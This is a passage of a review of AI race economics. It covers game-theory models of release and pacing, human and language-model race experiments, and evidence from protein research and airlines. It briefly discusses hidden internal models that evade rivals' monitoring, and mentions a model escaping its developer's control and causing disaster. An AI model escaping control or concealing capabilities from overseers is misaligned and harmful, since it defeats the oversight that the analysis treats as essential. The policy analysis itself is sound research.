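A safe model earns its developer 1 per period if the developer has the market to itself, while an unsafe one costs the developer *L* in liability. If the model is unsafe with probability *λ*, releasing it at once has an expected first-period payoff of (1 − *λ*) − *λL*. This is −0.10 when *λ* is 0.55 and *L* is 1, so a firm with reliable tests and no rival would test first.

A rival changes this, because the first firm to enter the market keeps more than half of it, a share *k*, after the second arrives. The table applies Choi and colleagues' formulas to this example, assuming that tests are perfect, that the two periods have equal weight, and that the models are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. Each number is the payoff to the firm making the choice.

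| Market share the first firm keeps | This firm's choice | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Test first | 0.225 | 0.090 |
| 80% | Release now | 0.260 | 0.175 |
| 70% | Test first | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| 70% | Release now | 0.215 | 0.175 |

If the first firm to release keeps 80 per cent of the market, each firm does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both firms release and get 0.175 each, though they would have got 0.225 each if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 per cent, a firm does better by releasing now only if its rival does too, which makes the game a stag hunt. Choi and colleagues describe the stag hunt's bad outcome, in which both firms release now, as a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

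The fear is rational here because two firms that release together split the market, so each expects to lose less from releasing too early if the other does the same. This assumes that a firm's liability shrinks in proportion to its market share, which fits a faulty product better than a disaster that a single copy of an AI model could cause.

Similar technology also encourages premature release. If the two models in the example were safe or unsafe independently, the chance that both were safe would fall from 45 to 20 per cent. A firm with a safe model would then often have no competitor in the second period, so a head start would matter less. At *k* = 70 per cent, each firm would test first whatever the other did. Choi and colleagues consider similarity realistic for AI, since developers use much the same methods and many products build on a few underlying models.

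They also expect the first-mover advantage to be large, because users' prompts and corrections help the first developer improve its model, and a better internal model helps its programmers build the next one. But they acknowledge that, according to some research, user data helps less where learning soon levels off.

### Waiting for a rival to find out

When tests are unreliable, similarity between models can have the opposite effect. If two models are either both safe or both unsafe, a firm can learn whether its own model is safe without releasing it, by watching what happens when its rival releases first. Each firm would therefore prefer to wait.

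Suppose that tests catch only 75 per cent of unsafe models, *λ* is 0.6, and the first firm keeps 60 per cent of the market. If its rival releases, a firm gets 0.16 by waiting and 0.10 by releasing too. If its rival waits, it gets 0.07 by waiting and 0.04 by releasing. Waiting is better either way, so neither firm releases and each gets 0.07, although each would get 0.10 if both released.

Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but entry is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' combined profit. In the example, society is better off when both firms wait if the harm from an unsafe model is more than about 1.2 times the total benefit of a safe one. If the harm were catastrophic, the firms' reluctance would therefore benefit society.

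In most of the calculations, firms release too early at lower levels of risk and wait too long at higher ones. At very high risk, they want to wait whether they compete or coordinate. Better testing does not reliably prevent premature release. It strengthens the firms' joint interest in waiting, but it also gives each firm one less reason to wait, because the firm no longer needs to learn from its rival's release.

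Choi and colleagues propose setting liability at *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the harm to society and *C* is the benefit to consumers for each unit of profit. If consumers gain as much as the developer, the developer should pay half the harm, because it receives only half the benefit. This makes the firms' joint interest match society's, but each firm still wants to be first. Choi and colleagues therefore also recommend reducing first-mover advantages and encouraging more varied technology, or regulating releases directly where that is not enough.

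One of their suggestions, public support for open-weight models, conflicts with their assumption that a developer can withdraw an unsafe model after one period. Withdrawal is impossible once other people have downloaded the model's weights.

### How rivals can stop together

*Racing to Ruin* models development rather than release. Two equal firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Advancing raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's, but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Only pushing the frontier forward creates this risk, so it disappears once both firms have stopped, and they continue to earn money from what they have built.

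Each firm compares the proportional gain in profit from advancing a little further, with its rival standing still, with the hazard rate. In symbols, a firm level with its rival at technology *t* is willing to stop once

∂ log *π*/∂*t*ᵢ ≤ *λ*(*t*)

where *π* is its profit, *t*ᵢ is its own technology and *λ*(*t*) is now the hazard rate. If another month of work would permanently raise profit by 5 per cent and carries a 3 per cent chance of disaster, the firm continues. If the chance is 6 per cent, it stops. The firm's patience makes no difference to this comparison, because the gain and the loss both apply to all of its later profits.

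Suppose both firms have reached the point where the condition holds, and firm A stops. Firm B sees this immediately. It could take the lead, but the gain is no larger than the hazard, so it stops too. Firm A can predict this, so it knows it can stop without being left behind. Fudenberg and Koh show that neither firm goes beyond this point if each can see the other perfectly and knows that the other is rational.

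The argument extends to any number of firms. Each firm knows that the others will see it stop, and that the last one left will prefer to stop too. Perfect observation removes the problem described in the previous section, where nine rivals were much harder to trust than one because each decided independently.

It also explains why these firms behave differently from the players in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), who go ahead even when the expected value is negative because they expect their rivals to build anyway. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can make its rival stop too, which ends the danger, so the size of the danger affects the firm's decision.

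Competition still makes the firms stop later than they otherwise would. With the parameters from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm whose rival never advanced would stop when the hazard rate had slightly more than doubled, while two firms that are level can continue until it has quadrupled. Until then, each behaves as though its rival were about to stop and leave it with a lead, but the rival continues too.

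The result changes if the danger remains after development stops, for instance because the finished models are themselves dangerous. Stopping then avoids only the additional risk from further progress, and the right-hand side of the condition becomes *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*), where *λ*′ is the rate at which the hazard *λ* grows and *r* is the discount rate. If *λ*′ = 0.05 and *r* = 0.1, a firm facing a hazard of 0.1 a year stops if advancing raises its profit by less than 25 per cent a year. At a hazard of 0.4, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Greater danger can therefore prolong the race, because firms that already expect a disaster have less to lose.

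### Slow news and doubtful rivals

Developers cannot always tell that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues during that time. If the delay is long enough, it can be an equilibrium for both firms to race forever, which is impossible with perfect observation.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard rate of 1. If the unit of time is a year, a disaster then arrives after one year of racing on average. Stopping first is worthwhile as long as the rival notices within an average of 15 years. The limit is this long because joint stopping is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever in this example, so even a small chance of reaching it is valuable. A delay in noticing is therefore a fairly weak obstacle to stopping here, if it is the only one.

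Doubt about the rival's intentions is a much bigger one. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. The outcome then depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other would be willing to stop. When a firm takes two years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, their formulas give three zones:

- Below about 9 per cent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
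- Between 9 and 17 per cent, there is one equilibrium in which willing firms stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops.
- Above 17 per cent, willing firms can still stop immediately, and racing forever becomes unlikely. At 50 per cent, two willing firms race forever with a probability of at most 4.4 per cent.

These thresholds are low only because the hazard rate is so high, at 1 a year. At 0.6 a year, the middle zone disappears, and firms race in every equilibrium unless each thinks there is at least a 38 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop.

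Faster detection does not always help. Suppose each firm puts the chance that the other is willing to stop at 8.3 per cent. If detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average, the firms can stop together. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they race in every equilibrium. If it takes less than seven months, they can stop together again, and the outlook is better than with slow detection because racing forever may no longer be an equilibrium.

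The reason is that two firms can either agree to stop on the same date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. With an agreed date, each firm is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If the rival is willing to stop and confirmation takes two years, waiting is worth 5.5 times a year's current profit, compared with 10 times for stopping on the agreed date. If confirmation takes six months, waiting is worth 8.1 times a year's profit, so a nervous firm is more likely to wait. Both firms then wait for each other, and the agreement fails.

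Faster detection does, however, make the gamble of stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival will notice and follow sooner. Detection can be fast enough to undermine an agreed stopping date but too slow to make any firm willing to stop first. If trust is low enough, even instant detection doesn't help. In the original example, firms race regardless of detection speed if they give each other less than about a 5 per cent chance of being willing to stop.

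### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for pacing in September 2026, allows for less extreme restraint than stopping forever. Its two firms can choose any speed and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the level that safety research has reached, and the hazard rises or stays constant as that gap widens.

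Firms can either race, always going at top speed, or pace, advancing together exactly as fast as safety research does. Which behavior can last depends on how the hazard compares with the profit a firm gives up by slowing down.

Suppose a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profit growth by 80 percentage points a year, and its rival's progress at top speed lowers it by 60. If both race, each firm's profit grows at 20 per cent a year. Suppose also that safety research advances at half of top speed. If both firms pace, slowing down to match safety research, each gives up 10 percentage points of growth. A firm that slows down alone gives up 40 points, because its own progress adds half as much to its profit growth and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before.

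| Constant hazard rate above the safety level | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing, because even a joint slowdown costs more than it saves |
| 10% to 40% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 40% a year | Pacing, because slowing down pays even against a rival that races |

In general, the two boundaries are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *α* is the growth from a firm's own progress and *β* is now the loss from its rival's progress. When the hazard rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

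The middle row resembles the stag hunt in the first section. Both firms would rather both pace than both race, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. One way to sustain mutual pacing is for each firm to pace as long as the other does and threaten to race forever if the other stops. The threat is believable because racing is also an equilibrium in this range.

Faster safety research reduces the danger and also makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at 90 per cent of top speed in the example, the boundaries would fall to 2 and 8 per cent, and a hazard of 20 per cent a year would rule out racing as an equilibrium. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the gap, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of danger even when safety research advances at almost the firms' top speed.

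Pacing can require the leader to give up its lead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader holds back in the meantime if safety research is close enough to its own level. If safety research is far behind, the leader races forever. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down against a rival that will always race is only about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. Even that small loss is enough that the leader slows down only if it expects its rival to pace after catching up.

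### Hidden internal models

A developer may have a more capable model internally than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the new capability. A firm can therefore break an agreement to pace development and build up a lead before the rival responds.

If the hazard in the example above is 20 per cent a year and firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year, pacing by both firms is worth five times a year's current profit, and racing by both is worth 3.3 times. With a lag of one year, secretly racing is worth 4.3 times, which is less than pacing. With a lag of two years, it is worth 5.3 times, and the agreement breaks down. Pacing survives if the lag is no longer than 20 months.

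Transparency affects whether pacing can survive only when the hazard is between 10 and 40 per cent. Below 10 per cent, pacing fails at any lag, and at 40 per cent or more, it can survive any lag. Racing by both firms also remains a possible outcome at every lag and every level of hazard, although Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test of stability here, which does not check whether a firm would carry out its threats.

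They assume that an internal model brings neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. But a developer could benefit from a secret lead much earlier by using the model to speed up its own research, and a model that escaped its developer's control could cause a disaster before anyone outside knew it existed.

### Knowing a rival's strength and knowing its restraint

Fudenberg and Koh's concern about hidden capabilities seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams in their model were often safer when they knew less about each other. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this finding depends on an extreme assumption, that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery and colleagues let luck affect the outcome, using a parameter called decisiveness to set how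 much a small lead in performance improves a developer's odds of winning. Armstrong's race is the case where decisiveness is infinite.

When two developers learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to get ahead. If a tiny lead is enough to win, the added danger in close races outweighs the added safety when developers are far apart. If luck matters more, it is usually safer for both developers to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. A developer that knows it is well ahead or well behind gains little by dropping precautions and tends to restore them, while one that does not know where it stands may keep taking risks in case the race is close.

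Emery and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as a case in which ignorance of a rival's progress encouraged speed. In their account, the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the American government to delay. The government pressed ahead, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. For plausible values, the risk rises as more of the danger comes from the loser. Developers that are behind tend to take fewer precautions, and each developer has less reason to take them when the outcome also depends on the other's actions. This is another reason to doubt that a cautious leader is enough to make a race safe.

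The models disagree less about transparency than they seem to, because they deal with different kinds of information. In Armstrong's and Emery's models, developers learn about each other's capability before making a single decision about precautions. They mainly learn whether cutting corners could win the race, and this can set off a race between close competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms learn whether their rivals are holding back and have time to respond, which can help to end a race.

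In practice, a disclosure that shows a developer has not secretly sped up often also reveals how close it is to the leader. Publishing internal test scores every month, for example, does both. An outside evaluator could avoid this by confirming that a developer had stayed below an agreed limit without revealing by how much. Fudenberg and Koh's work on trust suggests that even this could backfire if the evaluator reported quickly enough for each developer to wait for the other's result, but too slowly for either to risk going first.

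### Where the assumptions matter most

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two identical firms that agree on the hazard. Real developers disagree about it, and one that considers the danger small may keep going when its rivals would stop. Even if it is sincere, it looks to its rivals like the type that never stops, so developers need to trust each other's judgement of the danger as well as each other's honesty.

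More rivals probably make this harder, as in the previous section. Fudenberg and Koh's argument for any number of firms assumes perfect observation, and their analysis of doubt covers only two firms.

These models include no regulator that could order a stop or inspect a laboratory. Choi and colleagues consider liability and release rules only as adjustments to the firms' payoffs, and do not ask whether a government could enforce them. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model ignore the harm that unsafe AI could do to others, so the public might want them to stop much earlier than they do. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took some of that harm into account.

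The largest omission from these models is investment in safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, developers' spending does not affect how fast safety research advances. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms can test an AI system but cannot pay to make it safer, and Choi and colleagues describe adding that option as the natural next step for their work. These models can show when rivals might slow down, but not whether they would use the extra time to make their systems safer.

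## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

The firms in the previous two sections always choose whatever benefits them most, given what they know, but people often don't. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved in a simulated race. The participants were volunteers from Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for studies.

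### How to play

Two strangers each run a company in a technology race. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe move takes a company one step forward, and an Unsafe move takes it 1.5 steps. Each round also pays a few points, with A's payoff given first:

| | B plays Safe | B plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A plays Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

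After each round, the players see both moves and how far each company has got. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which makes the average length nine rounds. Whoever is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 points each.

The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The chance is the share of its moves that were Unsafe multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. If players tie, both face this risk. A loser faces none, however often it played Unsafe.

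Here is an invented five-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent.

| Round | A's move | B's move | Points (A, B) | Total steps (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 1.5, 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2, 2 | 3, 2.5 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 4, 4 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 6.5, 6 |

A wins by half a step and has 108.4 points including the prize. Three of its five moves were Unsafe, so it has a 36 per cent chance of losing all its points, which makes its expected earnings 69.4 points. B keeps its 6.6 points for certain. If B had played Unsafe in the last round, the two would have tied, and B's expected earnings would have been 37.1 points.

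An Unsafe move always earns more points in the round itself, but the setback reduces what players can expect from repeating it. Over nine rounds, two players who always play Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always play Unsafe can expect 61.2 points each if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27.2 if it is 60 per cent and 6.8 if it is 90 per cent. Someone who always plays Safe against a rival who always plays Unsafe gets 5.4. If these were the only two strategies, the 60 and 90 per cent versions would be stag hunts. But players can mix Safe and Unsafe moves, and a single Unsafe move is enough to beat someone who always plays Safe.

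### What the participants did

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by which of six gambles they chose, to predict Unsafe moves. The results supported neither prediction. People played Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble was not detectably related to how often they did so.

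After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent version, in which people played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the other two versions is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but this version ran months later with a different mix of people. About 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. The difference is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite.

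The clearest pattern, from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. The coefficient of 0.61 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8, so a person with a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a 65 per cent chance after an Unsafe one.

Even this result depends on the choice of statistical model. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a type of analysis that lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057). But the analysis may hide some real imitation. The players were matched at random, so if both members of a pair played Unsafe a lot, they may well have learned it from each other.

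The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just played Safe, being one step ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. This reduction is barely significant if the analysis accounts for each person's opening move (*p* = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the coefficients add up to a small increase in those odds. In simpler analyses that estimate one effect for all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

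Other research makes the title's claim more plausible than these data do. Fernández Domingos and Han cite tournament experiments going back to 1987, in which people often took bigger risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the prize. The size of the effect depended on the rules, gender and whether people had won or lost before.

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure in AI development. But everyone in their experiment had one rival and competed for the same prize, so the experiment had no comparison group under less pressure. It shows how people behave during a race, but not whether they would have been more careful with no rival or less careful with four.

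### The evolutionary models behind the game

The game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which simulates a population of developers, typically 100, that compete in races and tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Some always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and others, called "conditionally safe", open with Safe and then copy their rival's last move. The model's prediction is the mix of strategies that the population settles into.

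The first developer to complete a fixed number of steps wins. Unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as Safe ones but lose everything with probability *p*. Suppose that the prize is large and close, so that income along the way hardly matters. Two Safe developers finish together and share the prize. Two Unsafe developers also share it, but they finish sooner, which multiplies their earnings per round by *s*, and they keep them with probability 1 − *p*. Developers are therefore better off if everyone plays Safe when

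*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

which is 33 per cent if Unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast.

Safe play spreads only when the risk is much higher than this. If a developer is equally likely to meet a Safe or an Unsafe rival, playing Safe earns it half the prize against the first and nothing against the second. Playing Unsafe earns it the whole prize against the first and half against the second, which is three times as much before the speed bonus and the risk are counted. Safe play therefore spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers would be better off if they all played Safe, but they end up playing Unsafe because they copy the most successful. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone.

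With *N* developers in each race, the upper limit becomes

1 − 1/(*N* *H*ₙ *s*), where *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*

and the lower limit stays the same. The table shows the results for *s* = 1.5.

| Developers in each race | Dilemma zone (risk of a setback) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% to 78% |
| 3 | 33% to 88% |
| 5 | 33% to 94% |
| 10 | 33% to 98% |

The zone grows because a race with more developers is more likely to include at least one that plays Unsafe and beats the rest. In Armstrong's model, extra teams raised the risk by narrowing the gap between the top two. Here, the risk of Unsafe play grows even though all developers are equally capable. Most of the increase comes when there are few developers. Going from two to three widens the zone by 10 percentage points, while going from five to ten adds fewer than four.

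"Better off" refers only to the developers. When the chance of a setback is below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues describe Unsafe development as the best outcome for all and call this the innovation zone. They also tried a version in which a setback hurts rivals, and the limits of the zone did not change, but no version includes harm to the public. A 30 per cent chance of failure might be acceptable to investors in a new product, but not to anyone else if failure meant a catastrophe.

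If the prize is very far off, income along the way matters more and Safe strategies usually win. In that case, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking where setbacks are unlikely. They consider Unsafe play better for the group over a wider range of conditions when there are more developers, because each Safe developer pays the full cost of its precautions out of a smaller share of the market.

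Fernández Domingos and Han compared their volunteers with a version of this model that adds a fourth strategy, which opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival. When players strongly tend to copy successful strategies, the model predicts that nearly everyone plays Unsafe at maximum risks of 10 and 60 per cent and almost nobody does at 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, a conditionally safe player who meets someone who always plays Unsafe does better by losing. Staying half a step behind avoids the setback and earns 16.6 points over nine rounds, compared with an expected 6.8 for matching every Unsafe move. The volunteers showed no such drop in Unsafe play between 60 and 90 per cent. The model resembles their behaviour only with weaker copying and more random changes of strategy, so the match is fairly weak evidence that they were following these strategies.

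### Uneven networks of competitors

In Han's model, any developer can meet any other, but in reality a company like Google competes in many markets and a specialist in only one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places up to about 1,000 developers on networks, where each one races against and copies only its neighbours.

On a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results hardly changed. On "scale-free" networks, where a few hubs have very many links and most developers have only a few, Unsafe play became much less common in short races, and the hubs tended to play Safe. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made the best-connected developers play Safe permanently, many of the others followed. In long races, doing this to the largest hub alone was usually enough to make the whole population Safe,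 even where risk-taking was better for the group in the model.

This is only weak evidence that regulators could concentrate on a few central companies. The benefit of uneven networks largely disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of links, so it seems to depend on hubs earning more simply because they take part in more races, which makes others want to copy them. Frontier AI also fits such a network poorly, because nearly all of its developers compete directly with one another, which is closer to Han's original setting.

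### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 per cent. The human average was 56 per cent.

Averages don't show how differently the models played. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so it responded to risk much more sharply than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the players' opening sequences into 11 common patterns. People used all 11, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into one of two. Even a model with the same average as people would therefore be a poor substitute for a group of human volunteers.

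Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, two of OpenAI's small models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 16 per cent of its moves with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano's figures were 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's share of Unsafe moves rose steadily with the number of players.

These numbers are weak evidence about the effect of competition itself, because the payoffs also changed with the number of players. If everyone plays Safe, each company earns 1 point a round with two players, a third of a point with three and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 points with five. The prompts also got longer, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size. In separate two-player games, GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe only about 55 per cent of the time, so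 Unsafe play may jump between two and three players, but Pham and colleagues did not run matching two-player races that could confirm this.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and the effect of a new move 22 per cent of the time. The larger models may understand the game better, but sensible-looking moves don't prove that they do.

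Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. For the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, describing the company's executive as very risk-seeking instead of very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. This mostly shows that the models follow instructions. An AI agent helping to run a real company would probably be just as sensitive to what its employer tells it about risk.

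### From volunteers to companies

The volunteers decided alone, within two minutes, and could switch from Unsafe to Safe without penalty. At an AI developer, several people influence a decision. Engineers may ask for more testing, lawyers may warn about liability, and a board may worry about the next funding round. Developers also budget staff and computing power months ahead. A company's procedures might stop it from copying a rival's recklessness on impulse, but they could equally turn one hasty decision into a year-long policy. The experiment can't show which is more likely.

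The volunteers also risked only their own winnings, so the game contains no safety externality. Their Unsafe moves show that they were willing to gamble a couple of pounds, but not that they would endanger the public. Like Armstrong's model, the game leaves out the danger from developers that lose the race.

The tendency to copy a rival's last move is more likely to carry over to real companies. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people do much the same in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments unrelated to AI. But in this game, each player immediately sees whether the other played Safe or Unsafe. A real company cannot see its rivals' safety work so clearly, so it might mistake a fast rival for a careless one and cut its own testing in response.

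To test whether more competitors make people less careful, an experimenter would have to vary the number of rivals and adjust the payoffs to keep each player's expected reward the same. Comparing these players with a group that has no rivals would show how much of the risk-taking comes from competition. If one player's setbacks also cost the other players money, the experiment would test whether people become more careful when others share the harm.

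## Studies of competition and quality in other fields

Nobody can experiment on how the number of real AI developers affects safety, and a dozen companies are too few to study it statistically. Economists have far more data on scientists, airlines, banks and hospitals. More competition lowered quality in some of these fields and raised it in others, depending largely on what customers could see and who bore the consequences of mistakes.

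### Races to solve protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets more credit than the second. A team that takes longer produces a more accurate structure but runs a greater risk that another team, whose progress it cannot see, will publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how this pressure affects the quality of the work.

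Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit protein structures. Each entry includes standard measures of how well the structure fits the experimental data, so they could separate the quality of a team's work from the importance of the protein. They estimated importance by predicting citations from facts available in advance, such as the species a protein comes from and how many papers already discussed it.

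Among about 16,000 protein structures, unpromising proteins (those at the 10th percentile of predicted citations) had about a 6 per cent chance of having several teams working on them at once. The chance was 3.8 percentage points higher for promising proteins (those at the 90th percentile). Teams also finished the promising ones sooner and to a lower standard, as the first row of the table shows.

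| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Promising and unpromising proteins | 2.5 months less | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, beyond the difference found among less competitive scientists | 4 months less | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and other proteins | 2 months less | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: rival very likely and very unlikely | 6 months less | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

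Adjusting for protein size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. The gap also appeared among projects by the same lead scientist.

The second row comes from a more convincing test, which compared structural-genomics groups with other scientists. These groups are publicly funded consortia whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other scientists, so they had less reason to care about being first. The two groups' work was about equally good on unpromising proteins, but the other scientists did noticeably worse on promising ones.

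Structural biologists race more often to study human proteins because these matter for medicine. In a survey, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine either that another team was almost certainly working on the same project or that probably nobody was. Those who imagined a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, and cut repeats of key experiments and additional experiments the most, by 5 to 10 per cent. A survey of more than 8,000 researchers found similar responses in most of the fields it covered. Only about one in ten of the structural biologists contacted replied, and people may not do what they say they would.

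Structures that actually had competing teams were finished about five months sooner than others but were of practically the same quality, which fits less well with the other findings. Hill and Stein suggest that scientists react to the rivals they fear, while the archive records only the rivals who actually appeared. This is plausible, but it means the evidence for a loss of quality comes from comparing types of protein and scientist, not from counting competitors. If Hill and Stein are right, an AI developer's beliefs about what its rivals are hiding could matter more than how many rivals it has.

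Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that came second were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, although they received less attention. People can therefore rush even when the winner does not take everything. The first-mover advantage in AI may turn out to be small, but this finding makes that possibility a little less reassuring.

### Whether later work can repair the damage

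Later teams redid many of the rushed protein structures, which closed about three quarters of the quality gap. But a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment, at a typical cost of $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improvements that a slower first attempt would have made unnecessary.

They contrast this with a survey of egg proteins from hundreds of bird species. If its author had published after covering only half the species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating any work, so rushing does much less harm in a field like that.

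A developer can fix some faults in a released AI model fairly quickly by adding a filter, but it may have to repeat expensive training to remove a fault that the model acquired during training. Neither fix can undo the harm from a catastrophe that has already happened.

The structural-genomics groups also suggest that the kind of organisation matters. They worked in the same field with similar methods, but their funders rewarded coverage rather than being first. An AI laboratory with secure funding and a different measure of success might be similarly patient. But these groups mostly worked on simpler, less popular proteins and so avoided many of the races, which a developer that wants to stay at the frontier cannot do.

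### Airline safety after deregulation

Until 1978, the US government controlled fares and routes on domestic flights. After it stopped, airlines began to compete on price, and critics expected them to save money on safety. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviewed the evidence and found little sign that they had. The accident rate per departure was 54 per cent lower in the decade after deregulation than in the decade before, roughly in line with the earlier trend. Accidents that began with equipment failure, where poor maintenance should have shown up first, fell by 71 per cent among established airlines.

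The record of new airlines is less clear. Between 1979 and 1986, passengers on established airlines had a 1 in 11.8 million chance of dying on a flight, compared with 1 in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines. But only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths on domestic flights, each in a single accident. Studies that count all accidents generally find that new airlines were no more dangerous than established ones, and one finds that they had about half as many accidents, other things being equal.

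Airline deregulation left the safety rules in place. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to inspect airlines, and in the late 1970s it tightened its rules for commuter airlines, which fly smaller planes. The death rate among commuter passengers then fell by more than half, mainly because equipment failure, pilot error and weather caused fewer accidents. The airline record is therefore good evidence that safety can improve under price competition when a regulator enforces minimum standards, but much weaker evidence about an industry without such a regulator.

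### Profits and accidents

An industry's average safety record can hide worse records at its financially weaker companies. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the finances and accidents of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. A rise of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents the following year. For an average airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

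This estimate narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The relationship is stronger when Rose compares each airline with its own record in other years, so it probably doesn't arise just because some managers are good at both safety and making money.

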